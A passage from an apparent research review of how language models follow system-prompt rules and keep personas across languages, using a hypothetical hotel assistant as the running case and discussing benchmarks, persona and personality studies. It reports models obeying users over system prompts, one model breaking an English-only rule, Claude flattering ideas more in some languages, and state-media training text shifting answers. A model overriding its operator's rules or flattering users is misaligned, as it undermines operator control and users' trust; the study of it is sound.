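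There is good evidence that models can change language while keeping the content. Clément Dumas and colleagues used activation patching to change an answer's language and its concept independently, according to a summary in *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026). *Tracing Multilingual Representations* reports that altering a small number of features in the final layers changed the output language.

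Tamo and colleagues found the same division between language and content in the model's answers. When the instructions were in English and the exam question was in another language, Qwen3-32B used the right language in only 8% of its replies but answered 61% of the questions correctly. When everything was in one language, it used the right language in 45% of its replies and answered 52% of the questions correctly. They then trained only the last two layers, using questions on business subjects. On other subjects, the trained model used the right language in more than 99% of its replies to the mixed-language prompts and answered 74% of the questions correctly. The training examples included worked reasoning, which may account for the better answers, but changing the layers that set the language had not made the answers less accurate.

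Writing in a language may even be separate from identifying it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the internal representation of the word "Spanish" with that of "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and gave "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were nearly always the same across eight passages. A model could therefore keep writing in Spanish without using the information it would need to apply a rule about Spanish.

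The evidence on persona is mixed. *Personality Vector* (2025) took personality changes a model had learned from English dialogue and transferred them to Korean and Chinese models. Those models' personalities shifted in the intended direction, as one would expect if personality were largely separate from language.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found that persona and language are less cleanly separated in Qwen3-32B. In each of 31 languages, they averaged the model's activation vectors while it answered questions as its usual self, and again while it played roles such as a doctor or an alien. The difference between the averages gives a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. If persona were independent of language, this direction would be nearly the same in every language.

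| Comparison with the English direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A second English measurement | 0.969 |
| Spanish | 0.911 |
| Average of 30 other languages | 0.743 |
| Chinese | 0.621 |
| Swahili | 0.378 |

The similarity between two Swahili measurements was 0.886, so random variation can't explain most of the gap with English. Similarity to English was generally higher for languages with more text on the web, with Chinese as an exception. A machine translated all the roles and questions, and nobody checked the translations, so some of the differences may come from the wording. The assistant's direction in Spanish is nearly the same as in English, so Marta has less reason to worry than a hotel with Swahili-speaking guests would.

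None of these studies tracked a system prompt's rules through the model's layers as a conversation changed language, so there is little direct evidence on adherence. Facts and exam answers carry over between languages quite well, but a rule such as the ban on price promises also has to override the user's request. A model might represent the rule equally well in both languages and still give it less weight in one of them.

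If the layer-by-layer account is right, a language switch should affect some rules more than others. A ban on price promises is about meaning, which the middle layers could settle before any Spanish words appear. Formal address in Spanish depends on choosing *su* over *tu*, so the model must settle at least part of it in the layers that produce Spanish. Switching from English to Spanish should therefore reduce adherence to the formality rule more than to the price rule. If the model understands a language poorly, the user's question might never reach the middle layers in a usable form, and adherence to every rule could suffer.

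Activation patching could test this directly. A researcher would need an English conversation in which Marta refuses to promise the price and a Spanish one in which she promises it. If copying middle-layer vectors from the first into the second produced a refusal in Spanish, that would show that the rule's effect can be transferred without the language. A refusal in English would suggest that the two are transferred together. The researcher would also have to copy vectors from an unrelated refusal, such as one about late checkout, to check that the original vectors carried the price rule and not just a general tendency to refuse.

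## Experiments with the system prompt and the user in different languages

Tests of behavior give more direct evidence on adherence than studies of a model's layers. A researcher can write the system prompt in one language and the user's message in another, then count how often the model follows the system prompt. In some of these tests, the user's request doesn't conflict with the rule, as when Marta must keep to three sentences and a guest asks in Spanish about breakfast. In others, the user asks for something the rule forbids, as when Marta's guest asks about the price.

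When no other instruction conflicts with the system prompt, models follow its rules about equally well in different languages or slightly worse outside English, though some drops are larger. But when two instructions conflict, most models obey the higher-ranking one slightly more often if the two are in different languages.

### Rules that nothing opposes

Many tests of instruction following build on IFEval (2023), a set of English prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing a minimum number of sentences. Multi-IF (2024), and M-IFEval, Marco-Bench-MIF and XIFBench (all 2025), extended this approach to other languages. Moon and colleagues report that all four showed substantial differences between languages.

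The gap is now small for strong models. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *IFMTBench*, gave 15 models translation tasks with extra requirements, such as using the terms in a glossary, keeping a file format intact or writing in a formal style. They kept each task the same and wrote the request in seven languages. The scoring is strict, so a translation that uses every glossary term but breaks the file format scores zero. These are some of the scores for tasks with one requirement:

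| Model | Request in English | Request in Spanish | Request in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

On average, a model's scores in its best and worst languages differed by about 0.05. The gap was 3.3% of the average score for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26.9% for the smallest Qwen model. The requests represent a user's own requests, so the scores measure how well models understand instructions in each language, not how much weight they give to a system prompt.

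Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, assembled 1,000 system prompts from short pieces, such as a role, a style or a request to reason step by step. Three small models answered questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi on academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgment. In one condition the system prompt was always in English, and in the other it was in the language of the question.

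With English system prompts, average accuracy was slightly lower, and the models gave the same answer in all five languages slightly less often. Accuracy and reply length also varied significantly more between languages. Lechen Zhang and colleagues call the loss marginal and think the convenience of a single English prompt may outweigh it.

However, these experiments measured how often models answered correctly, not how well they followed the system prompt. Instructions that set a role or a style, such as "answer like Shakespeare", tended to lower accuracy, in part because models sometimes prioritized the style over the task. A model that ignored such an instruction might therefore have scored higher.

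### A coding agent's system prompt in four languages

*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) measured adherence itself, using the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks, 22 of which could be removed without breaking the assistant's tools or security rules. For each of the 22, Mason wrote a probe, a user message meant to make the model break that block's rule. Mason used Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to translate the system prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish, and kept the user's messages in English. This is the reverse of Marta's situation, where the system prompt stays in English and the guest changes language.

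These are the average adherence scores over the 22 probes, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

Three models did best with the English prompt, and Claude Haiku's performance dropped the most in Spanish. Mistral did worst in English and best in Mandarin.

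Scores on some individual rules differed much more between languages than the averages did. One block forbids the assistant to use its to-do list while committing code (saving a set of changes). Claude Haiku scored 1.00 on this rule in English and 0.00 in Mandarin, and Gemini did the opposite.

With only 22 probes, a few such swings can change the average a lot. Claude Haiku's drop of 0.117 in Spanish is equivalent to failing 2.6 more probes completely (0.117 × 22). Its score fell from 1.00 to 0.22 on a probe where it should hand a complex analysis to a helper program called Explore. The translation had turned the program's name into the ordinary verb *explorar*. That mistranslation accounts for about 30% of the drop (0.78 ÷ 2.57).

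The Mandarin prompt had less than half as many characters as the English one, so Mason padded it with neutral filler to see whether length explained the differences. Overall, it did not, but the filler lowered Claude Haiku's Mandarin score on the Explore probe from 1.0 to 0.28, nearly as far as it had fallen with the Spanish translation.

Mason worked alone, and no native speaker checked the translations. Each probe ran three times at temperature 0, where a model tends to repeat itself, so the repeats are little evidence of how it would handle other messages about the same rule. For some probes, the model under test also judged its own replies. The number of these probes is 7 in the paper's text but 18 in a note on costs. If 18 is right, most of the scores depend on models judging their own replies.

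### Removing one instruction at a time

Mason also tested whether the instructions affect one another. In this kind of experiment, called ablation, the researcher removes one block, runs all the probes again and compares average adherence with the score for the full prompt. A negative change means the block had been helping. These are some of the results for Claude Haiku:

| Block removed | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
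|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give no time estimates | −0.140 | −0.094 | −0.021 | +0.078 |
| Create no new files | −0.099 | +0.064 | +0.002 | +0.066 |
| Avoid overengineering | −0.098 | +0.074 | −0.020 | +0.033 |
| Stay objective | −0.054 | +0.015 | −0.032 | +0.102 |

Removing any block lowered adherence in English, but removing most of them raised it in Spanish. Mason concludes that the instructions reinforce each other in English and interfere with each other in Spanish.

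A second round removed blocks in pairs. The average change was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish. The Spanish figure is so close to zero that the blocks may have had little effect on one another. Across blocks, the English and Spanish effects correlated at −0.274. With 22 blocks, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in five.

The full prompt's score could also explain part of the pattern. If Mason compared every removal with the same runs of the full prompt, an unusually good result in those runs would make all 22 removals look harmful. Claude Haiku's English score was the highest in the experiment, so it had more room to fall than its Spanish score. Mason did not test whether the difference between the two languages could be due to chance.

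### Turning commands into statements

Mason's explanation is that commands have different social force in different languages. "NEVER use this tool" relies on authority, and models may have learned from text that such an order is more personal or more forceful in Spanish than in English. A statement such as "This tool: disabled" doesn't rely on authority, so its effect should change less in translation.

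To test this, Mason rewrote the block about committing code as a list of what was disabled and what was required. Mason then measured the variance of each model's scores across the four languages, which is zero when all four scores are the same. Averaged over the four models, the variance fell by 81%, from 0.157 to 0.029. A version in brackets with a compact list reduced it by only 38%, which was not statistically significant.

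The other 21 probes served as controls because their blocks had not changed, and none showed as large a reduction. The rewritten block had a 1 in 22 chance of ranking first by luck (p = 0.045), which is the lowest p-value possible with 21 controls. If one control had shown a larger reduction, the p-value would have exceeded the usual threshold of 0.05.

Claude Haiku accounts for much of the improvement, since its score in Mandarin rose from 0.00 to 1.00. Gemini scored 0.00 in every language with every version, so its variance was zero even though it never obeyed the rule. In Mason's earlier test of the original wording, Gemini scored 1.00 on this block in Mandarin. Mason doesn't explain the difference, but it suggests that scores can change considerably from one run to another.

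The rewriting changed the instruction's structure as well as its social force, turning a procedure with conditions into a flat list. When Mason sorted all 22 blocks by how they were written, conditional procedures varied 2.9 times as much across languages as direct rules, which included plain commands of the form "Do X" and "Don't do X". Complicated conditions may therefore be a bigger problem than commands.

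In a final experiment, Mason rewrote three commands in the Spanish prompt. A command to use certain tools very frequently became *Frecuencia de uso: muy alta* ("Frequency of use: very high"). The average effect of removing pairs then moved from +0.010 to −0.055, towards the English pattern. Three blocks that Mason had not rewritten changed in the same direction, which Mason considers the strongest evidence that commands interfere with one another.

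But Mason had chosen the three commands because they showed the strongest competition in the previous round. Extreme results tend to be less extreme when an experiment is repeated, even if nothing has changed. Running the original Spanish prompt again would show how much of the shift came from the rewriting. Marta's rules are short, direct commands, so these results give the hotel little reason to expect that rewriting them would help.

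### When the user asks for the opposite

Most models can follow a rule when no other instruction conflicts with it, but far fewer follow it when the user asks for the opposite. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of opposing instructions, such as to reply in the data format JSON and to reply in plain English. When given only one instruction from a pair, every model followed it more than 94% of the time. When the system prompt contained one instruction and the user's message contained the other, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in 10% of cases, and the highest-scoring model did so in 96%.

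Moon and colleagues built XIH-Bench, a multilingual test of conflicts between instructions, in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. Each of the two conflicting instructions can be in any of the six languages, which gives 36 combinations, six of them with both instructions in the same language. The conflicts are between the system prompt and the user, the system prompt and a tool's output, or the user and a tool's output.

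The test covers four kinds of conflict, which concern the format of a reply, what to do with a passage, a rule about when to grant access, and a choice between two personas. In the passage conflicts, the higher-ranking instruction is to translate the passage and the lower-ranking one is a question about it. Each combination of languages has 100 examples of each kind.

The measure is the hierarchy compliance rate (HCR), the score with the conflict divided by the score without it. Suppose the system prompt asks for exactly three bullet points. A model follows this instruction in 90 of 100 replies when the user makes no competing request, but in only 45 when the user asks for five numbered points instead. Its HCR is 45 ÷ 90, or 50%. A second model that follows the instruction in 60 replies without the conflict and 45 with it would have an HCR of 75%, although both models follow the system prompt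 equally often under conflict. HCR measures how much the conflict reduces compliance relative to each model's own score without it.

When the system prompt and the user's instruction conflicted, the average HCR over the 13 models was 45.9% with both in English. It rose to 52.4% when only the user's instruction was in Hindi and fell to 41.0% when only the system prompt was in Hindi.

For Marta, the relevant languages are English and Spanish:

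| System prompt | User | Average of 13 models | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 45.9% | 97.2% | 73.5% | 37.8% |
| English | Spanish | 47.6% | 92.7% | 82.6% | 34.6% |
| Spanish | Spanish | 41.6% | 95.8% | 72.0% | 23.9% |
| Spanish | English | 43.0% | 93.5% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

On average, models followed an English system prompt slightly more often when the conflicting user request was in Spanish than when it was in English, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it slightly less often. Each figure for a single model comes from about 400 replies to conflicting instructions, so a difference of three or four points could be chance. The gaps between models are far larger. Translating the hotel's system prompt into Spanish would have lowered compliance for the average model and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and raised it slightly for GPT-5.

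GPT-5 averaged above 95% for every language when Moon and colleagues combined the three types of conflict. When only conflicts between the system prompt and the user were counted, its results ranged from 88.8%, with a system prompt in Chinese and a user writing in Spanish, to 97.2%. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the low figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not hold for Anthropic's current models.

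### Languages that are hard to overrule

Many of the models followed a higher-ranking instruction most often when it was in English. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average HCR over all types of conflict was 71.0% when that instruction was in English and at most 59.7% in any other language. English instructions were also among the hardest to overrule when they came from the lower-ranking source, while Hindi instructions were often the easiest to overrule.

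Instructions in other languages had more influence on other models. Qwen3-30B followed higher-ranking instructions more often when they were in Chinese, and was worse at overriding lower-ranking ones when those were in Chinese. Mistral-Small showed the same pattern with German, Spanish and French. Moon and colleagues call this effect implicit authority and attribute it to the languages each model specializes in.

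Being good at a language can therefore help or hurt adherence. A model that understands Spanish instructions very well is more likely to follow a Spanish system prompt, but it may also be more easily swayed by a guest who asks for something in Spanish. A test that measures only how well a model follows single instructions would miss the second effect.

### Does a change of language help the model tell instructions apart?

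Moon and colleagues found that HCR was on average 3.0 percentage points higher when the conflicting instructions were in different languages than when they were in the same language. They call this the language boundary effect. It appeared in 12 of the 13 models and, when they averaged the two directions, in every language pair. With the access rule excluded, the difference was still 2.4 points after they adjusted for the languages, the model, the type of conflict and the kind of task.

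They suggest that a change of language helps a model keep two instructions apart. They cite evidence that models process different languages in partly separate ways, and a study in which marking each part of the prompt with its source improved compliance. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not look inside the models.

Several of the paper's results fit poorly with the explanation that a change of language simply helps a model separate two sources. Most of the 3.0-point advantage came from conflicts between the user and a tool, where it was 6.2 points. The advantage was only 1.6 points for the system prompt against the user and 1.3 for the system prompt against a tool. It is hard to see why separating the sources should help so much more when neither is the system prompt.

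The advantage did not consistently increase with the difference between the two languages. It was largest for English and Hindi, at 4.0 points, but among the smallest for English and Chinese, at 2.2 points, even though those two languages belong to unrelated families and also use different scripts.

Moon and colleagues suggest that models with weaker compliance depend more on the cue. After adjustment, the Mistral models gained 4.8 points, while the GPT models had no significant gain. But the Qwen models complied even less often than the Mistral models and gained only 2.4 points, so weaker compliance alone doesn't explain the difference. The gain also varied by task, from 4.1 points for format rules and 3.1 for translation to close to zero for personas.

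The results for individual models are also mixed when the system prompt and the user conflict. The table compares cases where the two shared a language with cases where they did not. The columns without a conflict show how often the model obeyed when the user's message contained only the task.

| Model | No conflict, same language | No conflict, different languages | HCR, same language | HCR, different languages |
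|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 97.7% | 72.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 97.8% | 97.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.0% | 96.2% | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.2% | 95.4% | 27.6% | 30.3% |

GPT-5-mini did clearly better when the languages differed, but GPT-5 did slightly worse. A lack of room for improvement would explain why GPT-5 didn't do better, but not why it did worse.

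The hypothesis also lacks a step, because a model can recognize that two instructions are separate without knowing which one to obey. If a model usually favors the user, a clearer boundary could help it identify the user's request and follow it even more often.

A control from Balp-Straffon and colleagues could test the hypothesis. They also put both opposing instructions in the user's message, where neither outranks the other. Three of their eight models followed an instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than in this control, so the system label itself gave it no advantage. They did not vary the language of the instructions, but someone could repeat the experiment with the two instructions in different languages. If models then followed the first instruction more often even within a single message, the boundary effect would have little to do with telling sources apart. If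 the effect appeared only when the instructions came from different sources, the hypothesis would be more plausible.

### When the two sides disagree about the reply language

The conflicts so far varied the language of the instructions but were about something else. A system prompt can also require one reply language while the user asks for another, and a single reply then tests both whether the model uses the right language and whether it obeys the rules.

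*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) included this dispute among six kinds of conflict. One side demanded a reply entirely in English and the other a reply entirely in French. Both demands were written in English. Across all six kinds of conflict, the six models followed the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of replies on average. Models generally followed instructions about language more reliably than limits on length, perhaps because they don't have to keep count as they write. Qwen 2.5 7B was an exception, since it always replied in the language the user asked for.

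Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, used an enlarged version of this dataset to study Llama 3.1 8B and included two examples of conflict between the system prompt and the user. In the first, the system prompt allows only French, and the user asks for a blog post about Japan written only in English. The model apologizes in English, explains that it can only respond in French, and then writes the post in French.

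In the second example, the demands are reversed. The model first says, in French, that it cannot write a post only in French. It offers one in English instead and later drifts into English. In both examples, it addresses the user in the language the user wanted and moves towards the system prompt's language for the post.

This makes the replies hard to score. Zeng counts a reply that mixes languages as obeying neither side. Geng and colleagues remove any comment about the conflict before they score a reply, so the first example would count as obeying the system prompt. The same behavior could therefore count as a failure in one study and a success in the other. Two examples from one small model are also too few to show how often this happens.

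*OctoBench* (2026), a newer test of coding agents, describes a harsher case in which the system prompt requires English only and the user writes, "Please answer in Chinese! I cannot read English!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the request, said its rules didn't allow it, and kept replying in English, sometimes offering simpler wording. MiniMax-M2.1, a Chinese model, switched to Chinese at once without mentioning the rule.

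Claude's replies obeyed the system prompt but would be useless to someone who could not read English. MiniMax broke the rule and helped the user. Only Claude's behavior would count as correct in a study of adherence, though MiniMax's might score higher in a study of whether users get replies in a language they can read.

A model that switches languages may have missed the conflict, or it may have detected the conflict and followed the user's request anyway. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) includes a test that separates these cases. The model is under a rule to stay in English, and the user's last message asks it to rewrite its previous answer in French. The test checks whether the reply stays in English. It also separately prompts the model to say whether the request conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction and whether its own reply broke one. If the model answers these questions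 correctly but still writes in French, it has recognized the rule but not followed it.

### Why the two kinds of test point in different directions

Part of the disagreement comes from which message changes language. Mason kept the user's messages in English and translated the system prompt. The same comparison in XIH-Bench also shows a loss, with average HCR falling from 45.9% with an English system prompt to 43.0% with a Spanish one and 41.0% with a Hindi one. The gains appear when the system prompt stays in English and the user's instruction is in another language.

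Much of this would make sense if models follow instructions more firmly in some languages than in others. When the system prompt and the user don't conflict, only the system prompt's language matters, and using one the model follows less firmly can only reduce adherence. In a conflict, the user's language matters too, so the model follows the system prompt more often if the user's request is in a weaker language.

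The strength of each language can't be the whole explanation. Spanish system prompts had an average HCR of 41.6% against Spanish requests and 43.0% against English ones, but they should have done better against Spanish if strength were all that mattered. German and French system prompts showed the same small reversal. Something about the difference between the languages seems to help a little, whether or not Moon and colleagues have identified the reason.

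The measures also differ. HCR divides the score with a conflict by the score without one, so it removes the losses that tests without conflicts measure. Suppose a translation lowers a model's score from 90 to 80 without a conflict and from 45 to 40 with one. The HCR stays at 50%, although the model breaks the rule more often after the translation.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that both Mason and Moon and colleagues tested, gave conflicting results. When the system prompt was in Spanish and the user spoke English, the model's adherence fell in Mason's test, but its HCR rose from 27.6% to 32.0% in XIH-Bench. That rise could be chance, and the two tests used different rules, so a claim about how Spanish affects this model would need the same rules tested both ways.

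A guest's question about breakfast in Spanish doesn't conflict with Marta's three-sentence limit, and these results suggest that a strong model would follow the limit about as well as before. When a guest's request does conflict with a rule, as with the ban on price promises, the choice of model would probably matter much more than the guest's language.

But none of these experiments reproduces the guest's switch at turn 6. XIH-Bench consists mostly of single exchanges, so if the system prompt and the user are in different languages, they are from the start. A model that keeps the price rule there might still break it when the guest switches after five turns in English.

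## Whether a persona stays the same in another language

When the guest asks "¿Con quién hablo?", the assistant should say that this is Marta of the Hotel Alameda. If it answers only "your virtual assistant", it has dropped the name. Besides a name and a role, a persona has a tone and traits, and people may expect the same character to hold the same opinions. Marta might introduce herself correctly in Spanish but be much chattier than she was in English. Or she might recommend a quiet room at the back in English, then tell the same guest in Spanish that the sea view is worth the extra money.

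The system prompt has rules about the name and formality, so losing either lowers adherence. It has no rule about which room to recommend, so a change of opinion doesn't break any rule, though the guest may trust Marta less.

Formal address makes it hard to say what "the same tone" means in two languages. In Spanish, "Would you like me to book it?" becomes either the formal "¿Quiere que se la reserve?" or the familiar "¿Quieres que te la reserve?" After five turns of English, the model has no earlier choice to copy. The guest's message is a weak hint, because the verb in "¿Me dejan la habitación...?" is formal in Spain but is the normal plural for everyone in Latin America. Marta has a rule that settles the choice, but if the hotel had asked only for a "friendly" tone, either Spanish question could be a fair translation.

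### Keeping the name and role

In XIH-Bench's persona conflicts, the model has to introduce itself while a lower-ranked instruction gives it a rival persona. Moon and colleagues report these average compliance rates for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Language | When the higher-ranked persona is in this language | When the rival persona is in this language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 74.2% | 69.7% |
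| German | 73.3% | 66.9% |
| French | 70.4% | 68.1% |
| Spanish | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Hindi | 65.5% | 71.8% |
| Chinese | 64.7% | 72.0% |

The language of the higher-ranked persona made a difference of almost 10 points, compared with about 5 for the language of the rival persona. For format rules, the language of the lower-ranked instruction mattered more. So for keeping a persona, the language of the system prompt seems to matter more than the language of the person trying to change it. Marta's system prompt is in English, which did best of the six languages.

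The figures combine all three pairings of system prompt, user and tool, so they don't separate out the cases where a user challenges the system prompt. GPT-5-mini was both the judge and one of the six models tested. The task is close to the guest's "¿Con quién hablo?", but the guest isn't proposing a rival persona. The model playing Marta is more likely to fall back on its usual identity as a nameless assistant, and the test doesn't measure that.

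A role can also affect how well a model answers. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, told models to answer exam questions as an expert in the subject and wrote that instruction in eight languages. These are some of the accuracy scores:

| Model | No role | Role in English | Role in Chinese | Role in Japanese | Role in Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
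| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 75.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.9% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.8% | 46.7% | 49.3% | 49.1% | 41.2% |

Llama's score in Khmer matches random guessing among four options. The model probably couldn't understand the Khmer instruction, and if so, the score doesn't measure whether it would keep a role it understood. Language skill can't explain all the results, though, because Qwen3 models of all four sizes did worst when the role was in Chinese, a language they handle well.

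Zhuang and colleagues think a role helps only when the model correctly understands the role and its field. To test this, they gave Qwen3-4B fuller descriptions of the expert in subjects where the role had lowered its scores. In college physics, the loss fell from 7% to zero. In questions about human aging, it fell from 4% to zero with a moderate description but returned to 3% with the fullest one, so more detail did not always help. These scores measure knowledge, and a model can answer an anatomy question correctly without sounding like an anatomist.

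### Personality scores in two or three languages

In 2026, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China published a study in *Royal Society Open Science* in which chatbots took a human personality test in different languages. The test was the Big Five Inventory-2, according to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*. Test-takers rate their agreement with 60 statements on a five-point scale. Their answers give scores for five broad traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotion and open-mindedness) and 15 narrower ones.

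The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Mandarin. They also tested Le Chat, which is French, in French. They asked the chatbots to answer as themselves and repeated the test 30 times in each language.

*Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (RedUSERS, 2026) reports that five chatbots' personalities differed between English and Mandarin, but not in the same way. ChatGPT and Le Chat were more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded in English. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was more open-minded, Gemini was more conscientious and less negative, and both Chinese models scored higher on trust and intellectual curiosity. This suggests that language alone does not determine how a chatbot's personality shifts.

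The researchers also compared the chatbots with people in the United States, China and France. No chatbot matched the profile of the country where it was developed, and the Chinese chatbots were very unlike the Chinese population.

The answers stayed consistent over the 30 repeats, so the shifts are unlikely to be chance. But with answers this consistent, even a shift too small for a hotel guest to notice, such as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, could be statistically reliable.

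### Whether the questionnaires measure anything in a model

A person who agrees with "I am tidy" draws on years of experience with their own habits, but a model has no such history and produces a likely answer. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) object that researchers have often given models Big Five tests without questioning the assumptions behind them. They check models' answers against six defining characteristics of personality. In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), the same team points out that people now also use these scores to compare systems and support claims about governance.

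A trait is supposed to predict behavior, so one way to settle the dispute is to check whether the scores do. St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes a study that did this with two established questionnaires, one of them 300 questions long. Larger models with post-training gave reliable scores that predicted how they behaved in other tasks. The researchers also looked at how people can manipulate these traits, which limits how stable they can be called. Because changing the language changes the prompt, a score that describes a model accurately in one language may not do so in another.

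Post-training may be a simpler explanation for the scores. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reports that seven models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. Those are the traits of a good assistant, and post-training rewards models for behaving like one. ChatGPT might have scored lower on agreeableness in Mandarin because its post-training had less effect in that language, not because it has a second, less pleasant character. The test scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

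### Tone in real conversations

Conversations are better evidence of tone than self-descriptions. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had asked Claude for something subjective, across three models and the 20 most common languages. Claude itself labeled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each conversation expressed. Anthropic then reduced the labels to four scales and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

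Claude's responses varied most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigor. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and humor and praised people's ideas more often. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

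The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so two conversations in the same language can still differ a great deal. People who write in Hindi may also differ from people who write in Russian in ways the adjustment missed, and Claude may label warmth differently depending on the language.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences, but suspects that training for consistent values works better in languages with more data. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) suggests that the differences may also arise because the people who rate replies during post-training are mostly English speakers.

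A hotel might welcome some extra warmth, but warmth can also conflict with Marta's formality rule. Anthropic found that mirroring the user's tone and formality is one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's distinctive habits. A model with that habit would tend to answer a guest who writes *tú* with *tú* unless the rule prevented it.

### The same answer everywhere, or the right one

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) distinguishes consistency, which means giving the same answer in every language, from persona adherence, which means giving an answer that fits the stated persona. In the paper's example, a model asked about literature may name Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish, even if the stated persona is a British user. A model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in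 every language is consistent but does not adhere to the persona.

They tested three models on 391 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each in eight languages. The prompts assigned a nationality, as in "You are a person from Mexico". Their measure of consistency corrects for agreement by chance:

consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model gives one answer in six of the eight languages and another in the other two. Of the 28 language pairs, 15 agree on the first answer and 1 on the second, so observed agreement is 16 ÷ 28, or 0.57. If chance agreement is 0.25, the score is 0.43. An invalid reply counts as disagreeing with all the others.

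| Model | Consistency, no persona | Consistency, with persona | Adherence to persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.424 | 49.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.618 | 58.4% |

Telling a model which nationality to adopt barely changed the scores, although it should have removed most of the disagreement between languages. The models tested are small and fairly old, so stronger ones may do better.

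In this table, consistency and adherence rise together because bigger models are better at both. They no longer rose together when Resck and colleagues trained the models to prefer whichever answer appeared in the most languages. With a persona in the prompt, Llama's consistency rose from 0.424 to 0.473, but its adherence fell from 49.9% to 43.1%. Qwen's consistency rose by more than Llama's, and its adherence hardly changed.

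They also looked for where in the model the language starts to affect the answer. In Llama, answers typical of a country linked to the prompt's language became much more common in the later layers, at about the depth where the model was settling on an answer (layers 22 to 25 of 32). Qian and Scherrer had found that the raw-text version of this model separates closely related languages at layer 24. The late layers may therefore change the answer as well as put it into words. This evidence comes from reading the layers without changing them, so it doesn't establish a cause.

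### Answers about China

A model can express different opinions in different languages even when nobody has assigned it a persona. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each came from, and rated the Chinese answer more favorable in 75.3% of comparisons. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Fortune*.

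The proposed cause is the training text. In one large public collection, Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese documents to news that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. That is 1.64% of the Chinese documents, and about 41 times as many as come from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained Llama 2 13B further on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's.

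In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers give the example of asking the model in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The model first answered that China was, but after the extra training it answered that China is a democratic country. The researchers advise some caution, because recently seen documents influence a model more than older ones. The effect was weaker when they asked in English, which fits the difference between languages in commercial models.

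The models in the paper are now out of date, so the team repeated the tests. Co-author Solomon Messing reports on the blog solomonmg that every current model they tried still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the less free a country's press, the more answers in its language favored the government compared with answers in English. The correlation was strong (−0.89), but press freedom goes along with many other features of a country.

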